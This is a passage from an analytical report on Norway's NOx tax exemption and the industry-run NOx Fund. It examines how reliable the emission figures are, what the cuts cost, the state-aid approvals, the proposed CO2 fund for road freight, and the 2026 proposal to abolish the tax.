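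The board has to act early because it must give three months' notice of a higher fee, and shipowners need time to order and install equipment. Quarterly reports show the board where emissions are heading, and high emissions in one year of a two-year period can be offset by lower emissions in the other. But if oil production or shipping rises sharply near the end of a period, new equipment may come too late to help.

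### The effect on honest reporting

Compliance used to depend on emission cuts that DNV had verified, but it now depends on total emissions, most of which firms report themselves. *NOx-avgift* (Forvik and Flæte, 2021), a presentation by the Norwegian Tax Administration, explains that the NOx tax relies on self-declaration. Exempt firms enter their emissions in the same quarterly return as other firms and use a code that sets the tax to zero.

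A shipowner who leaves 10 tonnes of NOx out of a report saves 110,000 kroner at a fee of 11 kroner per kilogram, compared with 40,000 at the old fee of 4. The missing tonnes also lower the total that the Environment Agency compares with the ceiling. Other participants lose a little because the Fund has less money for grants, but the lower total protects them from the penalty. When emissions are close to the ceiling, they have little reason to expose a false report.

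The rules also leave room for honest disagreement about which emissions are taxable. When a supply ship sails from a Norwegian port to an oil platform, its emissions are taxable until it arrives. If it continues to a second platform, that leg is exempt, but the tax applies again on the way back to port. A supply ship counts as having arrived when it unloads, and other special vessels when they reach the place where their work formally begins. NOx-fondet acknowledged that the shipping rules were open to interpretation and advised owners who were unsure to draw a map.

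Several rules and incentives discourage underreporting. Firms must report the same figures to the Fund, the Tax Administration and the Environment Agency, but this does not catch a firm that gives all three the same false figure. The Tax Administration can charge additional tax for wrong or incomplete information. The Fund can demand the data behind a report and order a firm to measure its emissions, and Menon credits the Fund with improving the quality of the reported figures. A firm that wants a grant also has a reason not to understate its emissions beforehand, because the size of the grant depends on how far they fall.

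The state assigns few staff to supervision. Finansdepartementet cites Menon's estimates that the Tax Administration spends about one full-time position on the NOx tax, and the Environment Agency less than one on the tax and the agreement together. At the start of 2026, 711 firms were registered for the tax. A scheme in which self-reported totals determine whether everyone is penalized needs more independent checking than one that pays only for verified cuts, though none of this is evidence of widespread cheating.

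### ESA's decisions of 2018 and 2024

The exemption for the third agreement needed ESA's approval as state aid, as the earlier ones had. ESA approved it on 22 February 2018 for the years up to 2025, with an estimated loss of 14 billion kroner in tax revenue. It accepted that the tax alone would not lead to enough investment, because many measures cost more than the tax they would save. Any tax set too low for its target has this problem, and a higher rate would have made more of those measures worthwhile.

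To show that firms needed the exemption, Norway relied on two studies that the NOx Fund had commissioned. The first found that the full tax would have only a limited effect on production costs in offshore oil and gas, but ESA discounted this because the industry's turnover and profits had since fallen. The second estimated that the tax would have cost operators of ferries and high-speed passenger boats about 15% of their 2014 profits. The evidence was therefore weakest for the industry with the largest emissions, and both studies came from a fund owned by organisations whose members would benefit from the exemption.

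Norway applied for the two-year extension on 16 May 2024, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA) approved it less than four weeks later. ESA's *Prolongation of the temporary NOx tax exemption* (2024) puts the lost revenue for 2026 and 2027 at about 3.64 billion kroner. As in 2008, the agreement only had to benefit the environment as much as a tax at a fifth of the full rate, or 5.12 kroner per kilogram. Norway expected it to do more, and ESA accepted this.

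ESA also compared the exemption with other policies. Norway argued that tradable permits would probably fail because a few large emitters could influence the price. It also argued that a tax without an exemption would need a much higher rate, and that many firms could not pass the cost on to their customers. ESA accepted both arguments and concluded that the agreement would cut emissions more than the tax alone. Two months earlier, Menon's evaluation for Norway's environment ministry had found it uncertain whether the first two agreements had cut emissions more than the tax alone would have.

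## What the Fund achieved and who paid for it

NOx emissions from businesses covered by the tax fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 2007 to about 90,000 in 2022. In a 2024 evaluation, Grieg and colleagues credit most of this fall to the tax and the agreements. They used firms' emission reports, the Fund's grant records, company accounts, and interviews with the Fund, the authorities, DNV and five participating firms.

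A 44% fall is weak evidence by itself that the Fund reduced emissions. Road traffic neither pays the NOx tax nor gets grants from the Fund, yet its emissions fell by 58% in the ten years to 2024, according to Norway's Ministry of Finance. Over the same period, emissions fell by 48% in domestic shipping, 34% in oil and gas and 22% in fishing. Newer engines and stricter rules lowered emissions from cars, and they could have done the same at sea. Measuring the Fund's effect therefore requires an estimate of what ships and platforms would have emitted without it.

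### How Menon estimated the effect

For each sector, Grieg and colleagues calculated emissions per krone of turnover in 2007. They multiplied this by the sector's turnover in each later year, after removing inflation, so that turnover stood in for production. They also assumed that general technical progress would have lowered emissions per krone by 1% a year in any case:

*Emissions without the policy = 2007 emissions per krone × later turnover × 0.99 for each year since 2007*

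Suppose a sector emitted 50,000 tonnes in 2007, its turnover grew by 20% up to 2022, and it then emitted 30,000 tonnes. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress:

| Technical progress per year | Estimated 2022 emissions without the policy | Avoided in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 tonnes | 30,000 tonnes |
| 1% | 51,600 tonnes | 21,600 tonnes |
| 2% | 44,300 tonnes | 14,300 tonnes |

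Using a rate of 1%, Grieg and colleagues estimate that the policy avoided 680,000 tonnes in the real sectors from 2008 to 2022, or about 45,000 a year. With rates of zero and 2%, they also found that emissions would have been higher without the policy. They treat the total as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The estimate compares Norway's actual emissions with what they would have been if the conditions of 2007, when the tax had barely begun to work, had continued. It therefore measures the combined effect of the tax and the agreements, and cannot show whether the Fund did better than the tax alone would have. It also includes the effects of every other rule that came later. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has tightened its NOx limits for new ships, and the latest limit is 80% below earlier ones in certain sea areas, including part of the Norwegian coast.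 Stronger climate policy has also reduced how much fuel is burned. Grieg and colleagues acknowledge that their method somewhat overstates what firms would have emitted without the tax and the agreements.

### The starting figure may be too high

Any error in the 2007 figure carries through to every later year, and that figure, 160,000 tonnes, is hard to reconcile with other evidence. When the state and the associations signed the first agreement, they put the emissions it covered at 128,000 tonnes, including industrial processes that the tax does not cover. The government had expected the tax to apply to about 55% of national emissions, which would have been roughly 110,000 tonnes.

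The evaluation's revenue figures also suggest a smaller fall. In 2022 prices, the full tax was worth 2.27 billion kroner in 2007 and 1.79 billion in 2022. Since the tax rate rose roughly in line with prices, the emissions covered by the tax must have fallen by about 20 to 30%, not 44%. The larger totals may include emissions on which no tax was due, but Grieg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

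If the right starting figure was 128,000 tonnes, the estimate of what firms would have emitted without the policy is a quarter too high. Assuming constant turnover and no technical progress, the error would be 32,000 tonnes a year, which is most of the estimated average effect of 45,000 tonnes.

Reporting also changed as firms replaced standard values with measurements. The Fund told Grieg and colleagues that better reporting explains part of the recorded fall in emissions, especially under the third agreement. An owner who replaces a high standard value with a lower measured one reports lower emissions even though the ship pollutes as much as before.

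Turnover is also an imperfect measure of production. During the 2008 financial crisis, turnover probably fell faster than the volume of production, so the method implies that firms would have emitted less that year without the policy. But if the tax and fees made firms produce less, turnover would have been higher without them, and the estimate of the policy's effect would be too low.

### The Fund's own count

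The Fund's verified projects add up to a lower total of 440,000 tonnes, or about 30,000 a year. Grieg and colleagues suggest that other causes, such as rules for ship engines, account for some of the difference.

The lower figure also has weaknesses. If all the equipment kept working as well as it did at verification, the cuts that the Fund credited in each period would imply a total of roughly 450,000 tonnes up to 2022. The count of 440,000 therefore seems to include little deduction for ships that later left Norwegian waters or went back to dirtier fuel. Grieg and colleagues agree that the effect on Norwegian emissions is probably somewhat smaller than the count, because some of the ships sail abroad.

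The two methods also give different timing for the effect. Grieg and colleagues find that it was especially large in the early years and has shrunk since. In the Fund's accounts it grows, because each year's projects add to those of earlier years. By March 2011 the Fund had credited only about 14,000 tonnes of yearly cuts. If the effect then was above its average of 45,000 tonnes, grants for equipment can explain less than a third of it. Either better reporting or an inflated starting figure would produce a large early effect.

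The Fund's projects therefore probably avoided a few hundred thousand tonnes of NOx over 15 years, compared with no NOx policy at all. That is substantial for a country that emitted about 200,000 tonnes a year when the scheme began. The 680,000-tonne figure is better read as an upper estimate of the effect of all changes after 2007.

### Ships, boats and platforms

Shipping made the largest cuts, and fishing also made large cuts for its size. Both could use SCR, which was relatively cheap. Oil and gas emissions stayed close to the estimate of what they would have been without the policy, so Grieg and colleagues conclude that the industry made no large cuts, although it paid the highest fee.

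The main reason is probably cost. According to Offshore Norge, offshore emissions depend mainly on how much energy the platforms use and how efficiently they produce it. Cutting these emissions often means replacing the power supply of a platform at sea. Before 2015 the Fund gave the industry little support.

But the estimate is least reliable for this sector. Oil companies' turnover follows the price of oil, so a fall in the price lowers the method's estimate of what they would have emitted anyway. One company, Equinor, also dominates the figures, so a change in how it reports can shift the result for the whole industry.

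Offshore emissions fell by 16,567 tonnes in the ten years to 2024. The Fund credits the offshore measures completed from 2018 to 2024 with cutting 3,938 tonnes a year, so even if none of them would have happened without a grant, most of the fall had other causes.

### Which projects needed a grant

Researchers have no direct test of whether the funded projects would have happened without the grants. The Fund approves almost every eligible application, so they cannot compare firms that got grants with similar firms that did not. Grieg and colleagues instead interviewed firms, which said the grants had been decisive for several projects. The shipping company Ulvan Rederi thought the Fund had brought new boat technology forward by ten years. The firms know their own plans best, but their answers may be biased because they benefit from the grants.

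The type of equipment is a better indication of whether the cuts depended on the tax and the Fund. An SCR system only removes NOx, so few shipowners would buy one without a charge, a grant or a rule. Projects that used SCR, alone or with other measures, produced 41% of the credited cuts, and most of these cuts probably depended on the tax and the Fund together. The case is weaker for batteries, new engines and energy-saving equipment, which also save fuel and CO2 tax.

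The cost of recent projects strengthens this doubt. In 2022 the average measure cost about 1,000 kroner for each kilogram of NOx it removed per year. The Fund pays at most 500 kroner per kilogram, so the owner has to pay the other 500. At the 2023 fee of 11 kroner per kilogram, the owner saves 110 kroner in fees over ten years. The remaining 390 kroner must come from something else, such as lower fuel bills or a customer who wants a cleaner ship. The larger these other benefits are, the more likely the owner would eventually have invested without the Fund.

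### What each kilogram cost

The average investment in projects that received Fund grants ranged from about 200 to 1,100 kroner per kilogram of yearly NOx reduction, and it has tended to rise as the cheapest cuts have run out. If the equipment lasts ten years, this comes to 20 to 110 kroner for each kilogram removed.

These costs are uncertain for several reasons:

- Equipment lasts from 5 to 30 years. A life of 20 years would halve the cost to 10 to 55 kroner.
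- The calculation charges the whole investment to NOx, even when an electric ferry also saves fuel and cuts CO2.
- It leaves out running costs, interest and the income that a ship loses while it is in the yard.
- Some firms spent more than they had told the Fund, and nobody corrected the figure after the Fund had paid.

Grieg and colleagues think the true cost is lower than their figures, mainly because much of the equipment lasts longer than ten years.

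In 2022 the tax was about 24 kroner per kilogram. A tax at that rate would have led firms to make the cheaper cuts but few of those that cost 100 kroner per kilogram, unless the equipment had other benefits. The Fund therefore paid for measures that the tax alone would not have produced. These measures reduced emissions further, but they were worthwhile for society only if they prevented enough harm to justify their cost.

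Cutting NOx in towns is clearly worth the cost, since the estimated health damage there is 98 kroner per kilogram or more. But ships and fishing boats made most of the cuts, and they emit mainly outside towns. For Norway as a whole, Grieg and colleagues also cite a UN Economic Commission for Europe estimate of €4.40 in damage per kilogram in 2015 prices, or roughly 40 kroner. By that estimate, the early projects were good value, but an average project from 2022 needed large fuel or climate benefits to justify its cost.

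Grieg and colleagues value the total health benefit at 16 to 278 billion kroner, a range too wide to be of much use. They got the upper figure by assuming that all 680,000 tonnes would have been emitted in large towns, and the lower one by valuing each tonne at the tax rate. Both figures depend on the estimate of 680,000 tonnes.

### The Fund's latest figures

From 2018 to 2024 the Fund paid almost 5 billion kroner to completed and verified measures. Finansdepartementet gives the breakdown by industry, from which the last column follows:

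| Industry | Projects | Grants (million kroner) | Yearly NOx cut (tonnes) | Grant per kg of yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | 257 | 2,709 | 8,381 | 323 kroner |
| Oil and gas | 61 | 1,042 | 3,938 | 265 kroner |
| Fishing | 81 | 631 | 2,593 | 243 kroner |
| Industry and mining | 41 | 589 | 2,524 | 234 kroner |
| Railways | 1 | 0.5 | None listed | |
| Total | 441 | 4,972 | 17,435 | 285 kroner |

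Over ten years, the average grant comes to about 29 kroner per kilogram of NOx, more than the tax on emitting the same amount. The Fund also estimates that the measures it funded cut CO2 emissions by about 750,000 tonnes a year, two thirds of it in oil and gas.

Grieg and colleagues give a much higher figure for the cut in CO2, about 3 million tonnes a year, but they include unfinished projects. They value this cut at 25 billion kroner a year, or more than 8,000 kroner per tonne. That is far more than Norwegian firms pay to emit CO2, so their valuation is a poor basis for judging the Fund.

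The Fund also has a lot of unspent money. The company profile *Næringslivets NOx-fond (forening)* lists its equity in 2024 as 3.75 billion kroner, nearly four years of fees. Since the Fund pays only after the equipment works, it has probably already promised much of this money. Firms have thus paid in advance for cuts that may not happen.

### The tax the state gave up

If every firm had paid the full tax on its actual emissions, the state would have received 33 billion kroner from 2007 to 2022. It received 4.2 billion, mostly in the first two years. In 2022 prices, the money went as follows:

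| | 2007–2022, billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Full tax on actual emissions | 33.0 |
| Tax that firms paid | 4.2 |
| Tax that the state gave up | 28.8 |
| Fees that firms paid to the Fund instead | 13.2 |
| Difference that firms kept | 15.5 |

The state gave up about 2 billion kroner a year after 2008, and less than half of this went to the Fund. Firms kept the rest because the fees were lower than the tax. Dividing the total lost revenue by the Fund's 440,000 tonnes of avoided NOx gives about 65 kroner per kilogram.

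Most of that figure is a transfer from the state to firms rather than the cost of cleaning up. The sums are also gross, because firms could have deducted the tax from their taxable profits, and the state would then have collected less in other taxes. The tax would also have raised less if some firms had responded to it by producing less.

### How the state paid for part of the oil companies' fees

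In 2022, oil and gas companies paid the Fund 596 million kroner and received less than 2 million in grants. The rest was available for ships, fishing boats and factories. The oil industry nominally paid for other industries' equipment, but the state bore most of the cost through the tax system.

Norway taxes profits from oil and gas at 78% and other company profits at 22%. If a private oil company pays the Fund 100 kroner, its taxable profit falls by 100 kroner and its tax by 78, so the company loses only 22. When a shipowner receives the 100 kroner as a grant, the state collects 22 kroner in tax, which reduces its loss from 78 kroner to 56.

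The state loses even more on its own oil and gas. It directly owns about a third of the country's reserves, and Grieg and colleagues assume it bears a third of the industry's fees.

| | Private companies | The state's own share |
|---|---|---|
| Net transfer to other industries in 2022 | 396 million | 198 million |
| State's loss per 100 kroner paid in | 78 kroner | 100 kroner |
| Tax on the grant | 22 kroner | 22 kroner |
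| State's net loss per 100 kroner | 56 kroner | 78 kroner |
| State's net loss in 2022 | 222 million | 155 million |

In total, the state lost about 376 million kroner, or 63% of the transfer. It probably also lost some dividends, because it owns 67% of Equinor, but Grieg and colleagues did not include these. If a shipowner makes a loss and pays no tax on the grant, the state loses more.

The tax rules may also explain why the oil industry accepted the higher fee. In 2023, the oil industry's fee of 17 kroner per kilogram cost a private oil company 3.74 kroner after tax, less than half the 8.58 kroner that the 11-kroner fee cost an ordinary profitable shipowner.

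However, 2022 was an extreme year. Oil companies received about 1 billion kroner for measures they completed from 2018 to 2024. If they paid in about 600 million every year, they got back roughly a quarter of what they paid. Grieg and colleagues estimate that the state lost an average of about 300 million kroner a year from these transfers.

### The grant for Hywind Tampen

One grant to the oil industry was almost as large as the industry's fees for a year. Hywind Tampen is a wind farm with 11 floating turbines about 140 kilometres off the Norwegian coast. It supplies power to the Gullfaks and Snorre oil and gas fields, so they can run their gas turbines less. The Fund supported it with 566 million kroner, and Enova, a state body that funds climate and energy technology, provided 2.3 billion, according to Equinor's *The world's largest floating offshore wind farm officially opened* (2023).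 Equinor's *Hywind Tampen approved by Norwegian authorities* (2020) gives the total investment as close to 5 billion. The two grants would cover about 57% of that, and the Fund's alone about 11%.

Before construction, the government's petroleum agency expected the wind farm to cut emissions by about 1,000 tonnes of NOx and 200,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Hywind Tampen*. On that NOx estimate, the Fund paid 566 kroner per kilogram of yearly reduction, above its usual limit of 500. The agency may have rounded its estimate down, since a cut of 1,132 tonnes would bring the grant within the limit.

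The whole project cost about 5,000 kroner per kilogram of yearly NOx reduction, five times the average for measures in 2022. Spread over 20 years, that is 250 kroner per kilogram, far more than the likely harm from NOx emitted so far out at sea. The wind farm makes sense only as a way to cut CO2 and develop floating wind power, so the Fund was supporting a project whose main benefits had little to do with the Fund's purpose.

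Equinor told Grieg and colleagues that the wind farm would probably not have been possible without the Fund, and that the Fund's grant had made it profitable. This may be true, since a small grant can make the difference for a project that is close to breaking even. But Enova's grant was four times as large, and a company has good reason to call every grant it receives decisive.

The grant also shows how hard it is to say who paid whom. The wind farm's owners are Equinor, private companies and Petoro, which manages the state's oil and gas holdings. Some of the oil industry's fees thus came back to the industry, and part of that money went back to the state.

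### Would the full tax have ruined firms?

The case for the exemption depended partly on how much the full tax would burden firms, and the Fund has paid for research on this question more than once. To prepare for talks about an agreement after 2027, it asked for an update of a 2016 study of how a higher tax would affect firms, according to Vista Analyse's project announcement, *Consequences of increased NOx tax as an alternative to extended environmental agreement* (2024).

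Grieg and colleagues used company accounts for 2008 to 2022 to check how often the full tax would have turned a firm's annual operating profit into a loss. It would have done so in 217 of 7,334 cases, or 3%, counting each firm's accounts for one year as one case. These cases involved 107 firms. All of these firms were already making close to zero profit, and they employed 0.7% of the people who worked in profitable firms.

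The full tax would have affected industries very unevenly, lowering total operating profits by 6% in shipping, 1.5% in fishing, 0.2% in industry and mining, and 0.1% in oil and gas. For about 6% of shipping companies, the extra cost would have exceeded their entire operating profit, while for three quarters it would have been less than 13% of it.

The number of firms making a loss could have been higher or lower than calculated. The calculation assumes that firms would have made the same emission cuts without grants. Those cuts would have cost them more, so Grieg and colleagues think somewhat more firms would have made a loss. But firms could have reduced their losses by raising some prices or cancelling their least profitable voyages. A footnote describes the extra burden as the whole tax, without subtracting the fee that firms would no longer have paid. If Grieg and colleagues calculated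 it that way, they overstated the burden.

A company can also have an operating loss in one year without being close to bankruptcy. The evidence supports helping a minority of shipping companies, perhaps for a few years, but not exempting the oil industry, which accounted for about half of the tax revenue the state gave up in 2025.

### Low running costs and unchecked reports

The scheme is cheap to run. The Fund spends about 20 million kroner a year, roughly 2% of the fees, on its staff, systems and outside services such as DNV's. The state needs fewer than two full-time positions for the scheme.

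Grieg and colleagues estimate that reporting takes firms about seven full-time positions in total, assuming half a week for each of the 726 firms that reported in 2022. This is probably too low. Equinor alone expected to need about five positions in 2024 and 2025 to adapt to a new official requirement for measuring and reporting emissions. The drilling company Transocean needed far less, a week and a half of work a year, but that is still more than the assumed half week. Firms would have to report the same emissions under a plain tax, so most of this work would be needed even without the Fund.

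The public cost is low partly because the Tax Administration does not check the emission figures that participants report. The Fund and DNV do some of this checking instead. The Tax Administration told Grieg and colleagues that errors in the figures do not cost the state any revenue, because participants pay no tax. If everyone paid the tax, the agency would need about one more full-time position, and possibly many more.

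Grieg and colleagues argue that underreporting also hurts firms, because they end up paying for larger cuts than necessary. This is hard to follow, since a firm that underreports pays a smaller fee and helps keep the reported total below the ceiling. The figures showing a fall from 160,000 to 90,000 tonnes come from the same reports, so the lack of checks weakens both the scheme's enforcement and the evidence for its results.

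### Menon's ranking of the alternatives

Grieg and colleagues compared the third agreement with three alternatives: the earlier type of agreement, the existing tax without an exemption, and no NOx policy at all. In the table, 1 is the best result:

| | Third agreement | First two agreements | Tax alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of emission cuts | 1 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 4 |
| Certainty of meeting the target | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
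| Lowest cost for a given cut | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1 | 4 |
| Lightest burden on firms | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The third agreement ranks first on emissions partly because of the tax rates it was compared with. Grieg and colleagues used the rates that Parliament set, and they note that a higher tax would have cut emissions more. The emissions ranking therefore does not show that a fund cuts emissions more than any tax could.

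The agreement ranks first for certainty because of its ceiling and collective penalty, but the evidence for their effect is weaker than the ranking suggests. Norway met its revised treaty limit in 2017, the year before the third agreement took effect. Some of the firms that Grieg and colleagues interviewed seemed unaware of the participants' collective target or of how it had changed in 2018. These firms had acted because of the Fund's grants and advice. The penalty may still have had an effect through the Fund's board, but it is untested because nobody has ever had to pay it.

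The tax ranks first on cost partly because it also gives firms a reason to produce less. Grieg and colleagues call a tax without an exemption the best alternative to the present scheme. They base this judgment on economic theory and research; Norway has never tried such a tax for long enough to measure its effect. They recommend a new study of what emission cuts cost the different participants, to find out what tax rate would be enough to meet the target.

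## 2016 to 2026: the proposed CO2 fund and the proposal to end the NOx tax

Menon favoured a plain tax, but Norwegian business had been asking since 2016 for a similar fund for carbon dioxide. It didn't get one, and in 2026 the finance ministry asked whether Norway still needed the NOx tax, on which the NOx fund depends.

### A fund for lorries

European Commission officials had noticed the Norwegian model by September 2011, when they wrote in a staff paper on pollution from shipping that they would explore ways to encourage similar funds, run by industry and public bodies. Høibye, then head of the Fund, quoted the passage in a 2012 talk under the heading "EU want more NOx-funds", which overstated the officials' commitment.

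In Norway the next candidate was road freight. The country's 70,000 lorries emitted about 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and their owners paid more than 1.2 billion kroner in CO2 tax on fuel, according to Hovi and Pinchasik (2016), in *A CO2-fund for the transport industry*. The business confederation NHO had commissioned this study from the Institute of Transport Economics. NHO wanted hauliers to pay a lower charge to a fund, which would help them buy cleaner vehicles. Hovi and Pinchasik worked out the design together with NHO and the NOx Fund:

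| Feature | Proposed CO2 fund |
|---|---|
| Duration | Ten years from 2018 |
| Fee | About 0.90 kroner per litre of fuel, 80% of the CO2 tax |
| Participation | 25% in the first year, 80% in the last |
| Grants for vehicles | Up to 80% of the extra cost compared with a diesel vehicle |
| Grants for filling stations | Up to 50% of the investment |
| Higher running costs | No support |

The average lorry owner paid about 17,000 kroner per lorry in CO2 tax each year. The proposed fund's fee would have been about 13,700 kroner, so joining would have saved only 3,400, or a fifth of the tax. A shipowner who joined the NOx Fund in 2008 saved about three quarters of the tax. The grants would have been the main attraction for hauliers. By the formula for the NOx Fund, a fee of 0.90 kroner per litre and an 80% grant give a firm the same incentive to buy a cleaner lorry as a tax of 4.50 kroner per litre,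 which is four times the actual CO2 tax.

Hovi and Pinchasik compared six ways of dividing the money between biodiesel, biogas, electricity and hydrogen. Biodiesel did best because the vehicles cost little more than ordinary ones. If all the vehicle grants went to biodiesel, 2027 emissions would fall 0.9 million tonnes, or 32%, below the forecast, assuming biodiesel emits 60% less than ordinary diesel. Grants only for electric or hydrogen lorries would reduce them by about 7.5%.

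They also estimated the effect of letting shipping companies, fishing boats and vans join. This would raise the fund's first-year income from 220 million to 719 million kroner and the CO2 cut in the last year to 2.3 million tonnes, but only because all the grants would still go to heavy road transport. Shipowners and fishermen would have paid for other people's lorries, much as oil companies pay for ships through the NOx Fund.

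These estimates are optimistic. Hovi and Pinchasik assumed that every subsidised vehicle would replace a conventional one, so they made no allowance for hauliers who would have bought a cleaner lorry anyway. The fund would not have paid for fuel, and a lorry adapted for biodiesel can usually also burn ordinary diesel. A haulier could have taken the grant and then used whichever fuel was cheaper, as many owners of gas-powered ships later did. In their final report, Hovi and Pinchasik warned that sustainable biodiesel might be scarce and recommended also supporting the more expensive technologies.

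By June 2018 the associations and the authorities were discussing terms. Members would be exempt from the CO2 tax in return for a collective promise to cut emissions, according to THEMA Consulting Group's *Teknologiutvikling og incentiver for klimavennlig næringstransport* (2018), another report for NHO. THEMA considered batteries suitable for vans, city buses and short ferry routes, but expected hydrogen vehicles to remain rare until after 2025. It was hard to set a fair target because nobody knew when hauliers would be able to buy an electric long-distance lorry, whereas shipowners could already buy SCR when the associations signed the first NOx agreement.

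### Why Norway chose Enova instead

Parliament asked for a CO2 fund for heavy transport when it revised the 2017 budget. In the following session, members pointed out that they were still waiting for the government to act. The trade magazine MTLogistikk reported that NHO's head threatened to break off talks with the government over the delay. It also reported a vote in Parliament against the fund. The Labour Party, then in opposition, included a CO2 fund for commercial transport in its alternative budget for 2019.

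Two opposition politicians, Bastholm and Lysbakken (2018), proposed a CO2 fund for the oil industry as well. They wanted to finance it by raising the CO2 tax on offshore production, and to limit or end the industry's access to grants from the state body Enova. The committee majority in Stortinget's *Innst. 106 S* rejected this because the law requires the state's net cash flow from oil and gas to go in full into its pension fund. The NOx Fund avoids this rule because its fees never reach the treasury. The difference is partly formal, since the fees still lower the state's oil revenue through the tax system.

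The Green Tax Commission's objection to earmarked subsidies also applied to a CO2 fund. Such a fund would also have strained the budget more than the NOx Fund did. The NOx exemption came only a year after the tax, before the government had come to rely on the revenue, whereas hauliers were already paying the CO2 tax every year.

In 2019 the government gave Enova a new Zero Emission Fund to manage. The fund is a set of state grant programmes for commercial transport, with no membership and no tax exemption. Hauliers pay the full CO2 tax, so they keep the full incentive to drive less, but they can apply for grants towards cleaner vehicles. The state decides who gets the money, and hauliers owe nothing if their industry as a whole misses a target.

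The idea of a fund persisted. The environmental organisation ZERO preferred a CO2 fund like the NOx Fund in its proposals for the 2023 budget. Its second choice was to pass the CO2 tax revenue to businesses through a body such as Enova.

Enova has since received far more than the CO2 fund would have raised. In *Budsjettavtale om statsbudsjettet for 2027* (2026), five parties led by Labour agreed on 3 billion kroner for heavy transport and construction machinery. They also want Enova to consider raising its highest grant share towards 80%, the share NHO had wanted. The parties expect the money to cut CO2 by 126,000 tonnes a year. Even under state control, the grants would cost almost 24,000 kroner per tonne of yearly reduction, or 2,400 kroner per tonne if the vehicles and machines last ten years.

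### The ministry's case for ending the NOx tax

On 8 April 2026 the finance ministry asked for views on whether to abolish the NOx tax. KPMG's *Norway* (2026) gives the deadline for replies as 10 July. The ministry considers the tax to have served its purpose if Norway can meet its international NOx limits without it.

Norway emitted 120,531 tonnes of NOx in 2024, 42.7% less than in 2005, while the current limit requires a 23% cut. A stricter limit is due in 2030 under an EU directive that Norway has not yet adopted. Norway will propose a 53% cut from 2005, which would allow about 99,000 tonnes a year. The Ministry of Finance projects emissions of 91,200 tonnes in 2030, 73,000 in 2035 and 58,900 in 2040, mainly because cars and ships are moving away from conventional engines.

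Projected emissions in 2030 are therefore about 8,000 tonnes below the limit that Norway has proposed, which the EU has not accepted. If the EU insisted on a 57% cut, the limit would be about 90,500 tonnes and projected emissions would slightly exceed it.

The projection also assumes that the policies of August 2024, including the NOx tax, continue. The Ministry of Finance acknowledges that ending the tax could raise emissions somewhat, but does not estimate by how much. Several organisations had already warned the Environment Agency that ships meeting the strictest engine standard might replace older ones more slowly than the projection assumes.

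On the other hand, actual emissions in 2023 and 2024 were lower than projected. Climate policy is also getting stricter, and replacing fuel with electricity cuts NOx along with CO2. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Forbud mot fossilt brensel foreslås for deler av norsk industri* (2026) reported that the government's October 2026 budget proposed a ban, from 2030, on oil and gas for indirect heating in factories outside the emissions trading system. The five budget parties also want a target for raising the price of offshore CO2 emissions up to 2035, which would give oil companies another reason to replace gas turbines.

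The ministry's argument for ending the tax works only if the tax's sole aim is to meet the treaty limit. By the UN estimate, the NOx still emitted within that limit causes average damage of roughly 40 kroner per kilogram, which is more than the tax of 26.94 kroner. An economist who wanted the tax to reflect the damage would keep it after 2030.

Abolishing the tax would cost the state only about 45 million kroner a year, because almost nobody pays it. If the Fund closed, firms would save about 1 billion kroner a year in fees and lose about the same amount in grants.

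### Why the Fund depends on the tax

A shipowner who emits 50 tonnes of NOx a year pays the Fund 550,000 kroner at the 2023 fee. If the owner left the Fund, the tax would be about 1.35 million kroner at the 2026 rate. If the tax ended, an owner who left would pay neither. The owner might still value the Fund's grants, but would do best to join just before buying new equipment and leave afterwards. If most firms did this, the Fund would not collect enough in fees to pay for the grants.

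The emissions ceiling would also lose its force, because the penalty for exceeding it is a share of the tax. Finansdepartementet therefore expects that ending the tax would remove the basis for both the agreement and the Fund. The trade associations would then have to decide whether to close the Fund or continue it under new rules.

A tax can support a fund even when it is not in force. The process industry's sulphur fund has operated for years while its members were exempt from the sulphur tax, but the state could bring the tax back or tighten the factories' permits. But if Norway abolishes the NOx tax because it needs no further emission cuts, a threat to restore it will not be very credible.

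The Fund had equity of 3.75 billion kroner in 2024, so it would not run out of money immediately. It would have to spend what remained on cutting NOx, and it could support new projects with any money it had not yet promised to firms. But without a tax or fee, a firm would have less reason to pay its own share of a project's cost.

### Which cuts would last

SCR projects account for about 41% of the cuts credited to the Fund, and these are the easiest to reverse. NOx-fondet's *Beregning av NOx-utslipp fra skip med SCR-anlegg* gives the formula for a ship's emissions:

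*NOx emissions = fuel used × emission factor without SCR − urea used / urea factor*

Suppose a ship burns 1,000 tonnes of fuel and, without SCR, would emit 50 kilograms of NOx per tonne of fuel, or 50 tonnes in total. If it takes 2 kilograms of urea solution to remove 1 kilogram of NOx, and the ship uses 64 tonnes of solution, the SCR removes 32 tonnes of NOx and the ship emits 18. If the owner stops buying urea, the ship emits 50 tonnes again, even though the equipment is still on board.

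If urea again costs 6 kroner per kilogram of NOx removed and there is no grant for it, the owner's choice looks like this:

| Charge on NOx | Saved by running the SCR | Cost of urea | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tax, 26.94 kroner per kg | 862,000 kroner | 192,000 kroner | Keep it running |
| Fee, 11 kroner per kg | 352,000 kroner | 192,000 kroner | Keep it running |
| None | 0 | 192,000 kroner | Switch it off |

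The owner might still have to run the SCR because of an engine standard or a customer's contract. The NOx Fund has subsidised urea and the servicing of SCR systems on ships, but these payments would end once its money ran out.

Gas-powered ships are also vulnerable to price changes if their engines can burn ordinary fuel. In June 2012 Høibye reported that SCR provided 45% of the cuts under the first agreement, and gas and other alternative energy 8%. Under the second agreement, SCR had so far provided 20% and gas and other alternative energy 38%. The Fund's cuts had therefore come to depend less on the price of urea and more on the price of gas.

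Electrification is more durable. A ferry built to run on batteries cannot easily switch to diesel, and a rig connected to shore power has little reason to restart its turbines while that power is reliable and affordable.

According to Offshore Norge, a DNV analysis for the Fund in the spring of 2026 found that existing projects would probably cut NOx emissions by 20,000 tonnes less per year without the tax and the agreement. The main reason was the cost of urea.

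That figure is plausible but probably high. The Fund had credited about 36,000 tonnes of yearly cuts under the first two agreements and another 17,000 from 2018 to 2024. SCR's share of that total would be about 22,000 tonnes. Norway would lose 20,000 tonnes of these cuts only if nearly all the SCR systems ever credited were still in use in its waters and nearly all their owners switched them off. DNV also works for the Fund, which would probably close if the tax ended.

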